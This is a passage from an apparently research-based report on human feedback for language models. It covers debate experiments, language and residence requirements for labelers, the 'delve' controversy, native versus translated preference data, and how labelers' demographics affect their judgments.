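Newer experiments address some of these weaknesses. Michael and colleagues' judges started with no opinion about the stories, whereas *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used claims about COVID-19, on which the human judges already held beliefs, and debate still helped. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) used human judges without expertise in the subject and tested whether they needed help by measuring their accuracy before the debate. The difference its title reports between people and models matters because developers would like to replace human judges with cheaper models. The paper still describes its stand-in for a capability gap as imperfect.

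Asking judges to rate their own expertise does not seem to be a useful way to select them. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), judges who reported more expertise or confidence were not more accurate. Real expertise may still help, since people may rate themselves badly, but the result is a good reason to select judges with a test instead of a questionnaire.

*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies sandwiching to software. Users who may not be able to program direct a model that writes the product, and an expert who took no part assesses the result. Like the business owner in the objection to Cotra's proposal, these users lack technical skill, but only they know what they want. A programmer would judge the code better but might not know as well whether the program was what the user wanted.

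The older percentages may no longer apply, because GPT-4 and GPT-4-Turbo are far weaker than the models of 2026. Khan and colleagues found that more persuasive debaters made AI judges more accurate, which suggests that stronger models could make debate work better. However, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites experiments from 2025 in which debate did best of four oversight games, but success rates in all four fell as the supervised system became stronger relative to its overseer. Both findings could be true, because the stories in Khan and colleagues' experiment did not get harder as the debaters improved, and judges always had genuine quotations to rely on.

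Irving and Askell expected comparisons between forms of debate to carry over to future systems better than absolute accuracy figures. On that view, debate's advantage over a single adviser may well carry over, at least where judges can check some of the evidence. The 88% accuracy is much less likely to, and a developer shouldn't expect it from screened freelancers judging a current model's work in advanced mathematics.

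## Language and country requirements

Nearly all the labelers described so far judged text in English, but developers used different rules to decide whose English was good enough. DeepMind selected labelers by first language and residence, Anthropic by residence alone, and Meta by a grammar test. Over 96% of the data Ouyang and colleagues used for InstructGPT was in English, but many of their labelers lived in countries where English is not the majority language.

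### Native, fluent, resident or local

A developer who advertises for "native English speakers in the US" could want people who learned English as a first language, read and write it well, live in the US, or know how people there live. Developers usually check each of these differently, and each check produces different errors.

| Requirement | Usual check | Wrongly admits | Wrongly excludes |
|---|---|---|---|
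| Native language | The candidate's own statement | Someone who spoke the language at home but never learned to write it well | A Nigerian lawyer whose whole education was in English |
| Tested proficiency | A grammar, reading or writing test | A good test-taker who misses jokes and insults | A fluent speaker of Indian English whose usage the test counts as an error |
| Country of residence | The platform's location filter | A resident who reads the language poorly | A fluent speaker in the Philippines |
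| Knowledge of a culture | Often none, or a guess from the other three | Someone who left the country as a small child | A long-term resident who learned the language as an adult |

Candidates' own statements are the cheapest check and the easiest to cheat. Arends and Cleary, writing for Africa Uncensored, report that applicants to Mindrift, a company that recruits "AI tutors", normally send a CV and state their own proficiency, though they also have to pass quality checks later.

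A language test is better evidence, but whoever sets it has to decide which English is correct. In India, "preponing" a meeting means moving it earlier, and an American test might well mark the word as wrong. A developer with mostly Indian users could then reject labelers who write the way its users do. Ugwuanyi (2026), in *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes*, argues that telling labelers to put correctness first promotes the norms of countries such as the US and the UK. He cites a study of labelers in India, Kenya, Nigeria and three other countries who felt constrained by quality rules based on Western norms.

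A location filter is simple to apply, but residence is poor evidence of language skill, and the filter can exclude people who know a culture unusually well. For *CARE*, Guo, Naous and colleagues (2025) wanted questions about customs that Chinese, Arab and Japanese people take for granted. They asked native speakers studying abroad, who wrote 646 questions, drawing on social media posts about culture shock. People who have never lived elsewhere might not have thought to ask many of these questions, and a filter for residents of China or Japan would have excluded the students who wrote them.

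Native speakers don't automatically supply cultural knowledge, so a developer who wants to know about local customs has to ask about them. When Guo and colleagues searched an existing collection of questions and answers by native speakers, they judged only 457 of 14,210 Arabic examples to be about culture. Many of the examples they discarded were general questions, such as how many hearts an octopus has.

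That collection came from Aya, a project led by the research arm of the Canadian company Cohere. The full collection contains about 204,000 prompts and answers in 65 languages, and 2,997 people from 110 countries took part. *Aya Model* (Üstün, Aryabumi and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that the collection helped train to follow instructions in 101 languages. To test the model, the researchers recruited separate evaluators by language proficiency and paid them 30 Canadian dollars an hour. In seven languages, evaluators preferred the Aya model to an earlier kind of multilingual model 75% of the time.

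The researchers collected no formal demographic data on these evaluators. Language proficiency is probably the right requirement for judging whether an answer is fluent and follows the prompt, and age or birthplace matters little for that task. Age and birthplace would matter more if the evaluators were judging manners or politics, but without demographic data nobody could check whether they resembled the model's users.

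For the multilingual part of HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues required labelers to be fluent in the language they judged. A company called Translated supplied these labelers, who compared answers in 13 languages and had to justify each choice in 10 to 50 words of English. The English requirement excluded Koreans who speak only Korean, for example, though they have the most to gain from a model that works well in Korean.

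### Did labelers in Africa teach ChatGPT to "delve"?

In the spring of 2024, readers noticed that ChatGPT used the word "delve" far more than most people do. On April 7, the American investor Paul Graham wrote that the word was a sign that ChatGPT had written a text. Nigerians replied that they had learned such words at school and used them in formal writing long before chatbots existed.

In *How cheap, outsourced labour in Africa is shaping AI English*, the *Guardian* journalist Hern (2024) suggested that the model picked up its habit of using "delve" from the workers who gave it feedback. He wrote that AI companies send this work to countries where English-speaking labour is cheap, and that "delve" is much more common in Nigerian business English than in British or American English.

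Hern gave no figures for how often Nigerians use the word. The only workers he described were in Kenya, and they had reviewed disturbing content as moderators, which is different from writing or comparing answers. His explanation is correct only if Nigerians use the word unusually often, many of ChatGPT's labelers were Nigerian or wrote like Nigerians, and their feedback made ChatGPT use it more. OpenAI has not published enough about its labelers to establish whether many of them were Nigerian or wrote like Nigerians.

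The evidence on usage doesn't support him. Ugwuanyi looked up "delve into" in a large collection of online news and found it most often in Asian varieties of English, including those of Malaysia, Hong Kong and India. Nigeria and Ghana were not near the top. However, the collection covers news rather than business English, and it includes articles published after ChatGPT's release, some of which may be AI-written. The result also doesn't rule out that labelers in Asia passed on the word.

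Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, checked a second collection, the International Corpus of English, for 21 words that ChatGPT overuses. They found no sign that the words were especially common in any one variety of English. This evidence is limited because the collection has only about a million words for most varieties. In the news texts and Wikipedia pages they also examined, "delve" appeared once or twice per million words. If the word were twice as common in one variety, the collection would contain perhaps three occurrences from that variety instead of one or two, and a difference that small could easily be chance.

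Juzek and Ward also tested whether the later stages of training were responsible. They used two versions of Meta's Llama 2 model, one from before fine-tuning and RLHF and one from after, and measured how well each predicted the words in 10,000 scientific abstracts written by people and in ChatGPT's rewrites of them. The earlier version predicted the ChatGPT abstracts slightly worse than the human ones (scores of 1.633 and 1.616, where lower is better). The later version predicted them clearly better (0.886 and 1.051). The later training had moved Llama toward ChatGPT's style, but this test cannot separate the effect of human feedback from that of the rest of fine-tuning, or the effect of "delve" from that of other features of the text.

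Juzek and Ward then recruited 201 participants in India through Prolific and asked them to choose from pairs of abstracts, in which one had at least three of the overused words and the other had none. Overall, participants slightly preferred the abstracts without the words, but the difference was not statistically significant. When "delve" appeared in the first sentence, they chose the other abstract about 58% of the time. Juzek and Ward suspect that participants already associated the word with chatbots. They also concede that forcing ChatGPT to include particular words may have made those abstracts worse.

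Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, improved the design. They compared Llama 3.2 before and after its later training to find words whose use had risen, such as "nuanced", which went from 0.6 to 51.4 occurrences per million. They had the model write hundreds of versions of each of 50 abstracts, then chose 30 pairs of similar length and content that differed greatly in how many of these words they contained. This time the 400 participants came from countries in the Global South where English is official or widely used, 90% from Africa and 10% from Southeast Asia.

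Participants chose the abstract with more of the favored words 52.4% of the time. This figure comes from the 4,039 ratings left after the researchers excluded 46.8% of participants, mostly for failing attention checks. In a simple test, the probability of a departure from 50% at least this large by chance is below 1 in 100. However, that test treats all ratings as independent, even though each remaining participant gave about 19. Juzek and Ward also fitted a statistical model that allows for differences between people and between pairs of abstracts. It produced the same 52.4%, but the significance they report seems to come from a comparison with zero instead of 50%. The published figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so 52.4% is only about 1.5 standard errors above 50%, which is weak evidence of a preference.

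Even a faint preference could matter after training. In the Bradley-Terry formula, 52.4% corresponds to a gap in scores of about 0.096. If training ran until it had fully maximized the objective given at the start, it would multiply the odds of the higher-scoring answer by

e^(gap / β)

where β again sets the strength of the drift penalty. With β = 0.02, that is e^4.8, or about 120. Real training stops well short of this limit, and a reward model might not detect so slight a preference at all. Still, the calculation shows why labelers could cause a model to overuse a word without anyone noticing a strong liking for it in their judgments.

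Neither experiment shows that region is the cause. The 2025 experiment had no comparison group in Britain or the United States, where people might have made the same choices. It also didn't test "delve", because the researchers removed every abstract that contained any of the original 21 words. The study in India used different abstracts and words, so its results can't serve as the missing comparison. Juzek and Ward say that age, dialect, location or the task itself could explain the preference. A hurried labeler anywhere might take an impressive word as a sign of a good answer.

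ChatGPT's vocabulary has also changed in ways that are hard to explain by a fixed regional habit. In Juzek and Ward's samples, "delves" fell from 183 per million words in GPT-3.5's abstracts to 23 in GPT-4o-mini's, while "underscores" rose from 60 to 1,049. OpenAI might have changed its labelers, or labelers might have grown tired of "delves" but not yet of "underscores".

A model can resemble a group of people who didn't train it. In *I'm Kenyan. I Don't Write Like ChatGPT*, the writer marcusolang says that ChatGPT writes like the millions of people who had an education like his. The chatbot and those people could have learned from the same kind of formal prose.

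Researchers could test this directly by showing the same pairs to people in Nigeria, India, Britain and the United States, matched for age, education and pay. They would need roughly 4,400 independent ratings from each country to have a good chance of detecting a difference of three percentage points between any two. That is affordable, but until someone runs this test, "delve" is poor evidence for or against recruiting labelers in any country.

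### What feedback in English leaves out

Developers have three main ways to train a model for another language: ask its speakers to judge answers written in it, translate English comparisons, or train on English and hope that the lessons carry over. The third approach works to some extent. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT sometimes followed instructions in other languages, although its training data contained very few of them. But the general idea of answering a question carries over more easily than a sense of how to speak to a stranger.

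For example, Japanese speakers choose more or less polite verb forms depending on their relationship with the listener, and English verbs do not mark this. When a developer translates two English answers into Japanese, the translation system picks the level of formality, probably the same one for both. The original labeler's choice then contains no information about which level was appropriate, and collecting more of these comparisons would not add it.

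Translation can also remove the quality that a label was based on. If a labeler preferred an answer for its pun and the pun is lost in Polish, the label trains the reward model to favor a sentence that is merely odd. A legal answer keeps its meaning in translation but may become wrong, because tenants in Warsaw and Ohio have different rights.

Judging harm also requires local knowledge. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) describes a set of 400 English prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, each with versions in Yoruba and in Nigerian Pidgin, a language that mixes heavily with English. It reports that 228 of the prompts were new and that the rest were adapted from existing datasets, including prompts on election manipulation that had to be rewritten around Nigerian politics. Other prompts concern ethnic stereotypes or the kind of rumors that spread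 on WhatsApp in Nigeria. Labelers need to know Nigeria to judge these prompts in any of the three languages. A labeler from Texas, for example, could read every word of the English versions and still not see why a remark about a candidate's ethnic group might start a fight.

### Native and translated preferences compared

Guo and colleagues provide some of the best data on what native speakers' judgments add. Native speakers used a 1-to-10 scale to rate the cultural appropriateness of nine language models' answers to 3,490 questions about Chinese, Arab and Japanese life. The researchers paired the highest- and lowest-rated answers to each training question, trained four small models on these preference pairs, and tested them on 150 other questions per culture.

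| Model and stage | Chinese | Arabic | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B before training | 6.49 | 5.33 | 5.09 |
| Gemma2-9B after training | 6.89 | 5.84 | 5.28 |
| Mistral-7B before training | 3.53 | 2.11 | 2.34 |
| Mistral-7B after training | 3.61 | 2.38 | 2.35 |

The gains are modest, and Mistral-7B, which started out weak, hardly improved. Preference comparisons can train a model to choose the better of two possible responses, but they are a slow way to teach it facts it never learned. If a model has learned little about a country, its developer may therefore need to collect more text from that country before recruiting more labelers.

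Guo and colleagues also report that their data did better than general preference datasets with 3 to 17 times as many examples. That range seems to come from Arabic, where they had 644 training questions and the largest rival set had about 2,100 pairs, and Japanese, where the figures were 757 and 12,900. The Chinese sets were much closer in size, at 1,513 and about 2,000.

The larger rival sets consisted of translated English comparisons on general topics, with synthetic instead of human judgments. Because they differed from the new data in all three respects, the experiment can't show how much of the new data's advantage came from native judgment. The researchers also compared their data with the Chinese and Japanese parts of HelpSteer3, where fluent people had judged untranslated answers on general topics. They say their cultural data outperformed general preference data, which suggests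 that the choice of questions matters as well as the choice of labelers.

Other recent work shows that translated data is useful, but not that it is a full substitute. *CAPO* (2025) presents a training method that accounts for how strongly one answer is preferred. Using machine translations corrected by people, it reports gains of 16–33% in reward accuracy across several languages. These gains come from the better method and don't measure what is lost by using translations. The paper also warns that some other methods of carrying preferences between languages risk teaching "translationese", the stiff style of translated text.

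The usual tests have the same limitation. *CroCo* (2026) explains that the benchmark m-RewardBench measures whether reward models pick the better of two answers after translation into 23 languages. A reward model could score well by picking, in Korean, the answer that was better in English, yet still prefer answers that Koreans find rude. This hardly matters for mathematics, since a correct proof stays correct in any language. A developer could reasonably translate mathematical comparisons and reserve native speakers for questions of tone, custom and local harm.

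### Too few labelers and nobody to check them

Even large collections contain little feedback in most languages. *mR3* (2025) describes a set of about 140,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two models. The set covers 126 languages, but 52% of the votes are in English, 10% in Polish, 7% in Russian and 5% in Chinese. The other 122 languages average about 300 votes each. Polish has twice as many votes as Chinese because of who visited the site.

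Paid projects can set language quotas, but Wang and colleagues followed the mix of languages in their source of prompts. Of their 8,063 multilingual comparisons, about 2,400 were in Chinese and only about 170 in Indonesian, which has far more speakers than that share suggests. When selecting prompts, they also did not distinguish simplified from traditional Chinese, so they treated readers in Beijing and Taipei as one group.

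Finding and keeping careful judges in many languages would be harder than paying them. At Aya's rate of 30 Canadian dollars an hour, and 10 minutes per judgment, three judgments of one comparison cost 15 dollars. Two thousand comparisons in each of 100 languages would therefore cost 3 million dollars, which a large developer could afford. But the developer would also need to find three careful judges in every language and replace those who leave. Even in Arabic, Guo and colleagues relied on two main labelers and a third who checked a sample of 75 questions. Their ratings agreed closely (an alpha of 0.86), but three people can't represent every country from Morocco to Iraq, and a joke or custom from one country may not be understood in another.

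Agreement rates can mislead here as well. Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.857 for their multilingual pool and 0.896 for the general one, but the lower figure doesn't necessarily mean the multilingual labelers were less reliable. They gave milder verdicts, more often calling an answer only slightly better. Kappa measures disagreement relative to the spread of the scores, so it falls when people avoid the ends of the scale. Multiplying (1 − kappa) by the square of the published standard deviation gives a rough measure of the disagreement itself. By this measure, the multilingual labelers disagreed no more than the others (0.41 compared with 0.43). Wang and colleagues suggest that the multilingual labelers' milder verdicts reflect a different supplier's training or easier prompts.

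The screening methods that OpenAI and Meta used depend on researchers who can judge the test items. A team with no Yoruba speaker can't write an answer key in Yoruba, or tell a labeler who disagrees after careful thought from one who is guessing. It can hire a reviewer, but then it has to trust the reviewer's skill without checking it, or ask the company that supplied the labelers to check its own work. Justifications in English, like those Wang and colleagues required, let researchers see whether a labeler's reasons make sense, but not whether she misread the answer or judged a machine translation into English.

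## Who the labelers are and how background affects their judgments

A developer that requires labelers to have a degree, a particular first language or a particular country of residence also changes the mix of ages, ethnic groups and opinions among them, usually without meaning to. How much this matters depends on who the labelers are and how differently people from different backgrounds judge the same answer. Developers have published little about who their labelers were. Researchers know more about how background affects judgments, but most of their studies had people rate tweets, comments and emails rather than compare chatbot answers.

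### Three surveys of labelers

OpenAI surveyed the labelers on its summarization project and on InstructGPT, and Anthropic surveyed those on its early assistant project. Anthropic reported separate results for its select labelers and for the wider group of Mechanical Turk Masters who helped less regularly.

| | OpenAI summaries (2020) | InstructGPT (2022) | Anthropic, select group (2022) | Anthropic, wider group (2022) |
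|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 21 | 19 | 28 | 115 |
| Women | 62% | 44% | 46% | 52% |
| White | 43% | 32% | 68% | 82% |
| Black | not listed | 11% | 4% | 9% |
| Under 35 | 67% were under 40 | 74% | 46% | 25% |
| With a degree | 86% | 89% | 71% | 64% |
| Nationality or residence | 45% American, 30% Filipino | 22% Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi, 17% American | US residents | US residents |

Graduates made up nearly two-thirds or more of each of the four groups, though they are a minority of adults in the United States, the Philippines and Bangladesh. Only two of the 183 respondents said they were 65 or older. The groups differed most in where people came from, even within one company. Americans made up 45% of respondents on OpenAI's first project and 17% on its second.

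These surveys were voluntary, and two of them were very small. The 22% of InstructGPT respondents who were Bangladeshi were only four people, and more than half of the project's roughly 40 labelers did not respond. The true share of Bangladeshis could therefore have been anywhere from 10%, if no non-respondents were Bangladeshi, to 65%, if all of them were. Both extremes are unlikely, but 15% and 35% are quite possible. Anthropic's figures for its select group are more reliable because 28 of around 30 people responded.

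The choice of categories also affected the results. Ten of the 19 InstructGPT respondents identified as Southeast Asian, but only four gave a Southeast Asian nationality, all of them Filipino. The published list of ethnic groups has no entry for South Asians, so some Bangladeshis probably picked the closest option. This gap may partly explain why OpenAI said its labelers came mostly from the US or Southeast Asia.

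The surveys also don't show how many of the judgments used to train a reward model came from each demographic group. Mechanical Turk workers made most of the comparisons in Anthropic's select group, but the survey results don't separate them from the freelancers. White labelers were 68% of respondents but may have made a much larger or smaller share of the comparisons.

Both companies kept the surveys anonymous. This protected the labelers, and OpenAI assured those on its summarization project that their answers would not affect hiring or firing. But nobody can match the survey answers to the labelers' judgments, so nobody can use the surveys to tell, for example, whether InstructGPT's Filipino and American labelers preferred different model outputs.

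Developers have disclosed even less about the labelers for later models. Chalkidis audited about two dozen releases of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, Gemma and Qwen, up to GPT-5 in August 2025, and found few details about how developers selected and trained labelers or how labelers' backgrounds might have affected the data. Developers were mostly open about the form of the task, such as whether people compared answers or edited them.

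Chalkidis may have missed some of these details, because he worked alone and, as he notes, they can appear deep in the appendices of 100-page documents. He invited corrections. Developers may also collect demographic information without publishing it. Still, anyone studying who shaped a recent model's answers has to rely largely on surveys of people who worked on much older models.

### Datasets that connect judgments with people

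To measure the effect of background, researchers need several people to judge the same text and need to know something about each person. Few preference datasets have both, so the best evidence comes from datasets in which people rated one text at a time.

DICES, which Aroyo and colleagues published in 2023, is the dataset closest to a chatbot developer's work. Its labelers read conversations between people and a chatbot and judged the chatbot's behavior as safe, unsafe or "unsure". In DICES-350, one version of the dataset, the 104 people who remained after the researchers removed careless labelers each judged about 350 conversations. With about 100 judgments of every conversation, researchers can compare how different groups judged the same one. Most datasets have too few judgments per conversation for this.

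POPQUORN (Pei and Jurgens, 2023) covers more people but has fewer judgments of each text. *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (Schäfer, Combs and colleagues, 2024) describes it as 45,000 judgments from 1,484 people, who gave their gender, race, age, occupation and education. They rated the offensiveness of Reddit comments and the politeness of emails, and also did question-answering and text-rewriting tasks. For offensiveness, 262 people rated 1,500 comments, with an average of nearly nine ratings per comment. For politeness, 506 people rated 3,718 emails.

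Sap and colleagues (2022) studied toxic language using 627 tweets that people rated for hate speech on a five-point scale. Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026) calculated how much those raters agreed in *The Ghost Annotator*. Each tweet had about 5.5 ratings on average. All raters chose the same rating for only 2% of the tweets, and no rating received more than half of the votes for 63% of them. Lai and colleagues cite Sap's work as part of the evidence that people's beliefs, identity and demographics are associated with how toxic they find a message.

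People disagree a great deal about such texts, and their disagreement is related to their background. To find out how strongly, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, used DICES, POPQUORN and D3CODE, a dataset of offensiveness judgments by people from different countries. They measured how much judgments of the same text varied, and what share of this variation disappeared when they compared people only with others of the same gender, age group or race. They also corrected for chance differences between small groups.

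No single characteristic explained more than 1.7% of the variation in DICES, 2.6% in POPQUORN or 6.2% in D3CODE. Overall, pairs of people gave the same judgment 63–71% of the time. Pairs from the same group agreed more often than pairs from different groups, but never by more than 3.1 percentage points.

### How groups can differ while individuals stay unpredictable

Even percentages this small are compatible with sizable differences between groups. Suppose two groups of equal size judge a remark, and 60% of the first call it offensive while 40% of the second do. A developer would want to know that a chatbot making this remark would offend most people in the first group and a minority in the second.

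Suppose somebody has to guess whether one particular person found the remark offensive. Knowing the person's group raises the chance of a correct guess from 50% to 60%. Often, though, knowing the group doesn't help at all. If 70% of one group and 55% of the other find a remark offensive, the best guess for everybody is "offensive", which is right 62.5% of the time whether or not the guesser knows the group.

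For two equally large groups, the share of the variation that group membership explains is

share explained = gap² / (4 · p · (1 − p))

where the gap is the difference between the two groups' percentages, written as a fraction, and p is the fraction of all the people who find the remark offensive. With 60% in one group and 40% in the other, the gap is 0.2 and p is 0.5, so group membership explains 4% of the variation. The other 96% is disagreement within the groups. Two people from the same group agree 52% of the time in this example, and two people from different groups agree 48% of the time.

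Reversing the formula converts the figures for real datasets into gaps between groups. If opinion is evenly split overall, 1.7% of the variation corresponds to a gap of 13 percentage points, 2.6% to 16 points and 6.2% to 25 points. These conversions are rough, since most characteristics divide people into more than two groups and opinion is rarely split evenly. The percentages are also maximum values, so the typical gap is smaller for most characteristics. Still, a figure as low as 1.7% can reflect a substantial difference between groups.

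Researchers can detect a group difference only if they average over enough people. Wang and colleagues describe each judgment as the sum of three parts: how people in general see the text, how the person's group departs from that view, and how the person departs from the group. Averaging the judgments of n people from one group leaves the group's departure unchanged but divides the variance of the personal part by n. The table gives the typical chance error for the example with the 20-point gap.

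| People in each group | Typical chance error in the gap |
|---|---|
| 1 | 69 points |
| 4 | 35 points |
| 25 | 14 points |
| 100 | 7 points |
| 400 | 3.5 points |

In POPQUORN, about four men and four women rated a typical comment, too few to distinguish a real 20-point gap between the two groups from chance. Researchers have to pool many comments to detect a difference. With 100 people in each group, they could detect a 20-point gap from a single comment.

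Giving each person more texts to judge does not make up for having few labelers, because someone who is easily offended by one comment will probably be easily offended by the next. If two labelers from a group judge 500 answers each, the developer learns a lot about those two people but very little about the group.

An average can also hide how a group's members differ. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) gives an example from POPQUORN, an angry and crude comment about laws that tell women what to do with their bodies. Four men and four women rated how offensive it was, and the two groups had the same average. The men all chose middling grades such as "slightly" or "moderately" offensive. Two of the women found it not offensive at all, one chose the middle of the scale and one chose the top. With eight people this may be chance, but any one of those women would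 have represented the other three poorly.

### What a person's profile adds

*Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough test of whether demographic information helps to predict how individual people will rate a text. The researchers combined five datasets in which 2,614 people of known age, gender, race and education made about 147,000 judgments of texts' intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety or sentiment. They then trained Llama 3 8B, one of Meta's smaller models, to predict each person's ratings, using the same kind of output layer as a reward model.

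In one version of the experiment, the researchers gave the model only the text. In another they added the person's four characteristics, and in another they added an arbitrary number that identified the person without describing them. They repeated each main experiment 30 times from different random starting points.

The four characteristics made the model somewhat more accurate at predicting how people whose earlier ratings it had seen would rate new texts. The identifying number helped much more, because it let the model learn each person's habits from their other ratings. Adding the characteristics to the number improved the predictions by almost nothing. For people whose ratings the model had not seen, the characteristics improved predictions only negligibly over the text alone.

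The result for new people may seem surprising, because a real link between, say, age and offense should help predict their ratings too. Orlikowski and colleagues found that the earlier improvement came mainly from people whose combination of characteristics was unique in the dataset. For those people, the profile worked like an identifying number. The model could learn how one 62-year-old Black woman with a graduate degree rates comments, but not whether she was typical, because no one else in the dataset shared her profile.

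Unique profiles are common in datasets of this size. The version that Occhipinti and colleagues prepared has two genders, eight age groups, three racial groups and three levels of education, which makes 144 possible profiles. Only 251 people rated offensiveness, fewer than two per profile on average. White college graduates share a few crowded profiles, so many of the others must contain one person or nobody.

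This also suggests that the experiment included too few people. A model can hardly learn what distinguishes older Asian men from everyone else if the data include only two of them. With tens of thousands of people, it might have found patterns that hold for people outside the data. The experiment is strong evidence that demographic profiles do little to help predict individuals' judgments with datasets of the usual size, but weaker evidence that they never could.

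The result agrees with earlier work by some of the same researchers. Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026), in *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, summarize a 2023 paper by Orlikowski and others as showing that individuals often differ more than demographic groups do. Orlikowski and others warned against the ecological fallacy, the mistake of assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of its members. Also in 2023, Fleisig and others reached a different conclusion about how useful demographic information is compared with knowing who the person is.

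Wang and colleagues think much of the conflicting evidence comes from testing predictions one person at a time. They had language models predict whether a given person would call a text offensive, with and without that person's profile. They scored the same predictions person by person, averaged within each group, and averaged over everyone who had judged the text.

The profiles made almost no difference to predictions for individuals, and models that the researchers had specially trained did slightly worse with them. The squared error for averages over everybody fell from 0.191 to 0.128 for untrained models when they had the profiles and reasoned about them before answering, and from 0.120 to 0.075 for trained ones. Predictions of group averages also improved, but by less.

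Some of this improvement may have nothing to do with demographics. A model that gets only the text will tend to give the same answer for everyone who judged it, so the share of its answers that are "offensive" will be close to 0% or 100%. If 40% of people found the text offensive, a predicted share of 0% gives a squared error of 0.16. Adding profiles makes the model change some of its answers. Even if it changes them for the wrong people, the predicted share might rise to 20%, which cuts the error to 0.04. In line with this, the profiles improved the models' accuracy at predicting the majority's judgment much less, from 67.3% to 69.0% for the untrained models and from 68.4% to 68.6% for the trained ones.

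Wang and colleagues do have other evidence that the profiles were informative. They had the models predict separately whether a person's group would find the text more or less offensive than people in general, and models that reasoned about the profile made useful predictions. A profile of irrelevant facts would have been a good additional check. Schäfer and colleagues used such placebos when they had GPT-4o and Claude rate politeness and offensiveness. For instance, they assigned the models a certain height, zodiac sign and house number.

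### Why models cannot settle the question

In several recent studies, researchers asked language models to judge as members of different groups would. These studies are better evidence about language models than about people, but they show how far wrong a developer could go by replacing a varied group of labelers with prompts.

Schäfer and colleagues found that mentioning gender, race or age noticeably changed the two models' ratings, in contrast to some earlier studies. But a model told that it is an elderly woman can change its rating without moving closer to what elderly women think. Occhipinti and colleagues tested for this by comparing 23 openly available models' ratings of intimacy, offensiveness and politeness with the ratings that people in each group had given.

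When given no demographic profile, the models produced ratings closest to those of White and college-educated people, and about equally close to those of men and women. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, models without instruction tuning (the later training that teaches a model to follow requests) scored 0.089 higher for White people than for Black people. That difference is like moving more than a third of the answers one step along the five-point scale. For instruction-tuned models, the difference was 0.047.

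Adding a demographic profile tended to move the models' ratings toward those of majority groups and away from those of minority groups, especially for offensiveness. A model told to answer as a Black person could therefore be further from Black people's ratings than a model given no profile. Occhipinti and colleagues suspect that instruction tuning is the cause, because they did not find this asymmetry in models without it.

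These differences are also indirect evidence that White and Black labelers rated the comments differently, since a model could not have matched one group much better than the other if their ratings had been alike. Small groups make this comparison harder, because any prediction will fit the uneven pattern of three or four ratings badly. The researchers repeated the comparison using samples with equally few ratings and a measure that ignores how spread out the ratings are, and the difference remained. The equal match for men and women is less informative, because a model could match two groups equally well even if they disagree with each other.

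Kamruzzaman and colleagues tested five models with every combination of the labeler characteristics in five datasets. Including these characteristics helped most in judging toxicity, where four of the models did better with one to three characteristics than with none, but giving a model every available characteristic never produced the best result. On politeness, four of the five did best with no characteristics, and telling Meta's Llama model the labeler's race lowered its agreement with people from a kappa of 0.349 to 0.252.

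The gains on toxicity are probably somewhat exaggerated, because the eight characteristics in that dataset allow 255 combinations, and the best of 255 attempts will beat a single attempt without a profile partly by luck. The failures don't show that background is unimportant. Kamruzzaman and colleagues found no significant relationship, for any task or model, between how strongly a characteristic influenced people's ratings and how much it helped the models.

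They suggest that it matters whether the groups within a category react to the same words in the same way. If liberals take certain words as signs of toxicity and conservatives take them as signs of the opposite, political affiliation will strongly affect ratings, but the pattern may be hard for a model to learn and apply. A developer who tested labeler profiles on a model and saw no improvement could then wrongly conclude that it didn't matter who the labelers were.

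### Which judgments depend on background

Most of the evidence for group differences concerns offense, hate speech, toxicity, politics, safety and sentiment. DICES covers safety. Orlikowski and colleagues list studies that found effects of labelers' backgrounds on the other topics and on preferences between model answers, which are the subject of a dataset called PRISM. They also cite one group of researchers who, like them, found no relevant link with background.

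The effects seem to be strongest when a text is about the labeler's own group, as when gay or transgender people judge homophobic remarks. Averages over a whole dataset can hide this. Suppose two groups differ by 30 percentage points on one text in 20 and agree on average about all the others. If opinion on that text is evenly split, group membership explains 9% of the variation in how people judge it, but less than 0.5% on average across the dataset.

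How much people disagree also depends on what they are asked to judge. Besides the hate speech tweets, Lai and colleagues analyzed social media posts that people had rated for violence, again on a five-point scale and with nearly six ratings each. All the raters agreed on 36% of those posts, compared with 2% of the hate speech tweets. This may be partly because many posts contain no violence, which is easy to agree on.

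There is much less evidence about how background affects judgments of factual accuracy. POPQUORN includes question answering, but Schäfer and colleagues used only its politeness and offensiveness ratings, and Orlikowski and colleagues' collection contains no factual task. Researchers who study disagreement choose tasks where they expect to find it. When a question has a right answer, group differences probably come mostly from what people know. A nurse may spot a wrong dose that an accountant misses, but two nurses of different ages and ethnic groups should usually agree about it. If so, a developer can test for the knowledge directly and ignore the rest of the labeler's background.

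Questions of fact and questions of offense can still overlap. Whether a claim about crime and immigration is accurate is a question of fact, but people who care about the subject may check an unwelcome claim more carefully than a welcome one. A labeler's politics could then affect a judgment of accuracy, even though labelers are told to judge only the facts.

The judgments most likely to divide people may be a small part of the work for a general chatbot. Labelers marked about 7% of the prompts for InstructGPT's reward model as sensitive, 7.7% as asking for opinionated content and 1.1% as asking for a moral judgment. Together these are less than 16% of the prompts, even if none fell into two categories. That figure leaves out everyday matters of manners, such as how blunt an email should be. People in different groups may disagree about those too, though there is less evidence that they do.

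### Attitudes and demographic categories

Some apparent effects of age, race or gender are probably due to opinions that are more common in one group than another. Suppose half of women and 30% of men believe that insults online do serious harm. Suppose also that, regardless of gender, 80% of people who believe this call a certain comment offensive, compared with 30% of people who don't. Then 55% of women and 45% of men will call it offensive.

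Guessing a person's judgment from gender alone succeeds 55% of the time, while guessing it from the person's belief succeeds 74% of the time. With equal numbers of men and women, gender explains 1% of the variation in judgments and the belief explains 24%. Once the belief is known, gender does not improve the prediction. A researcher who recorded only gender would correctly report a difference between men and women but miss its cause.

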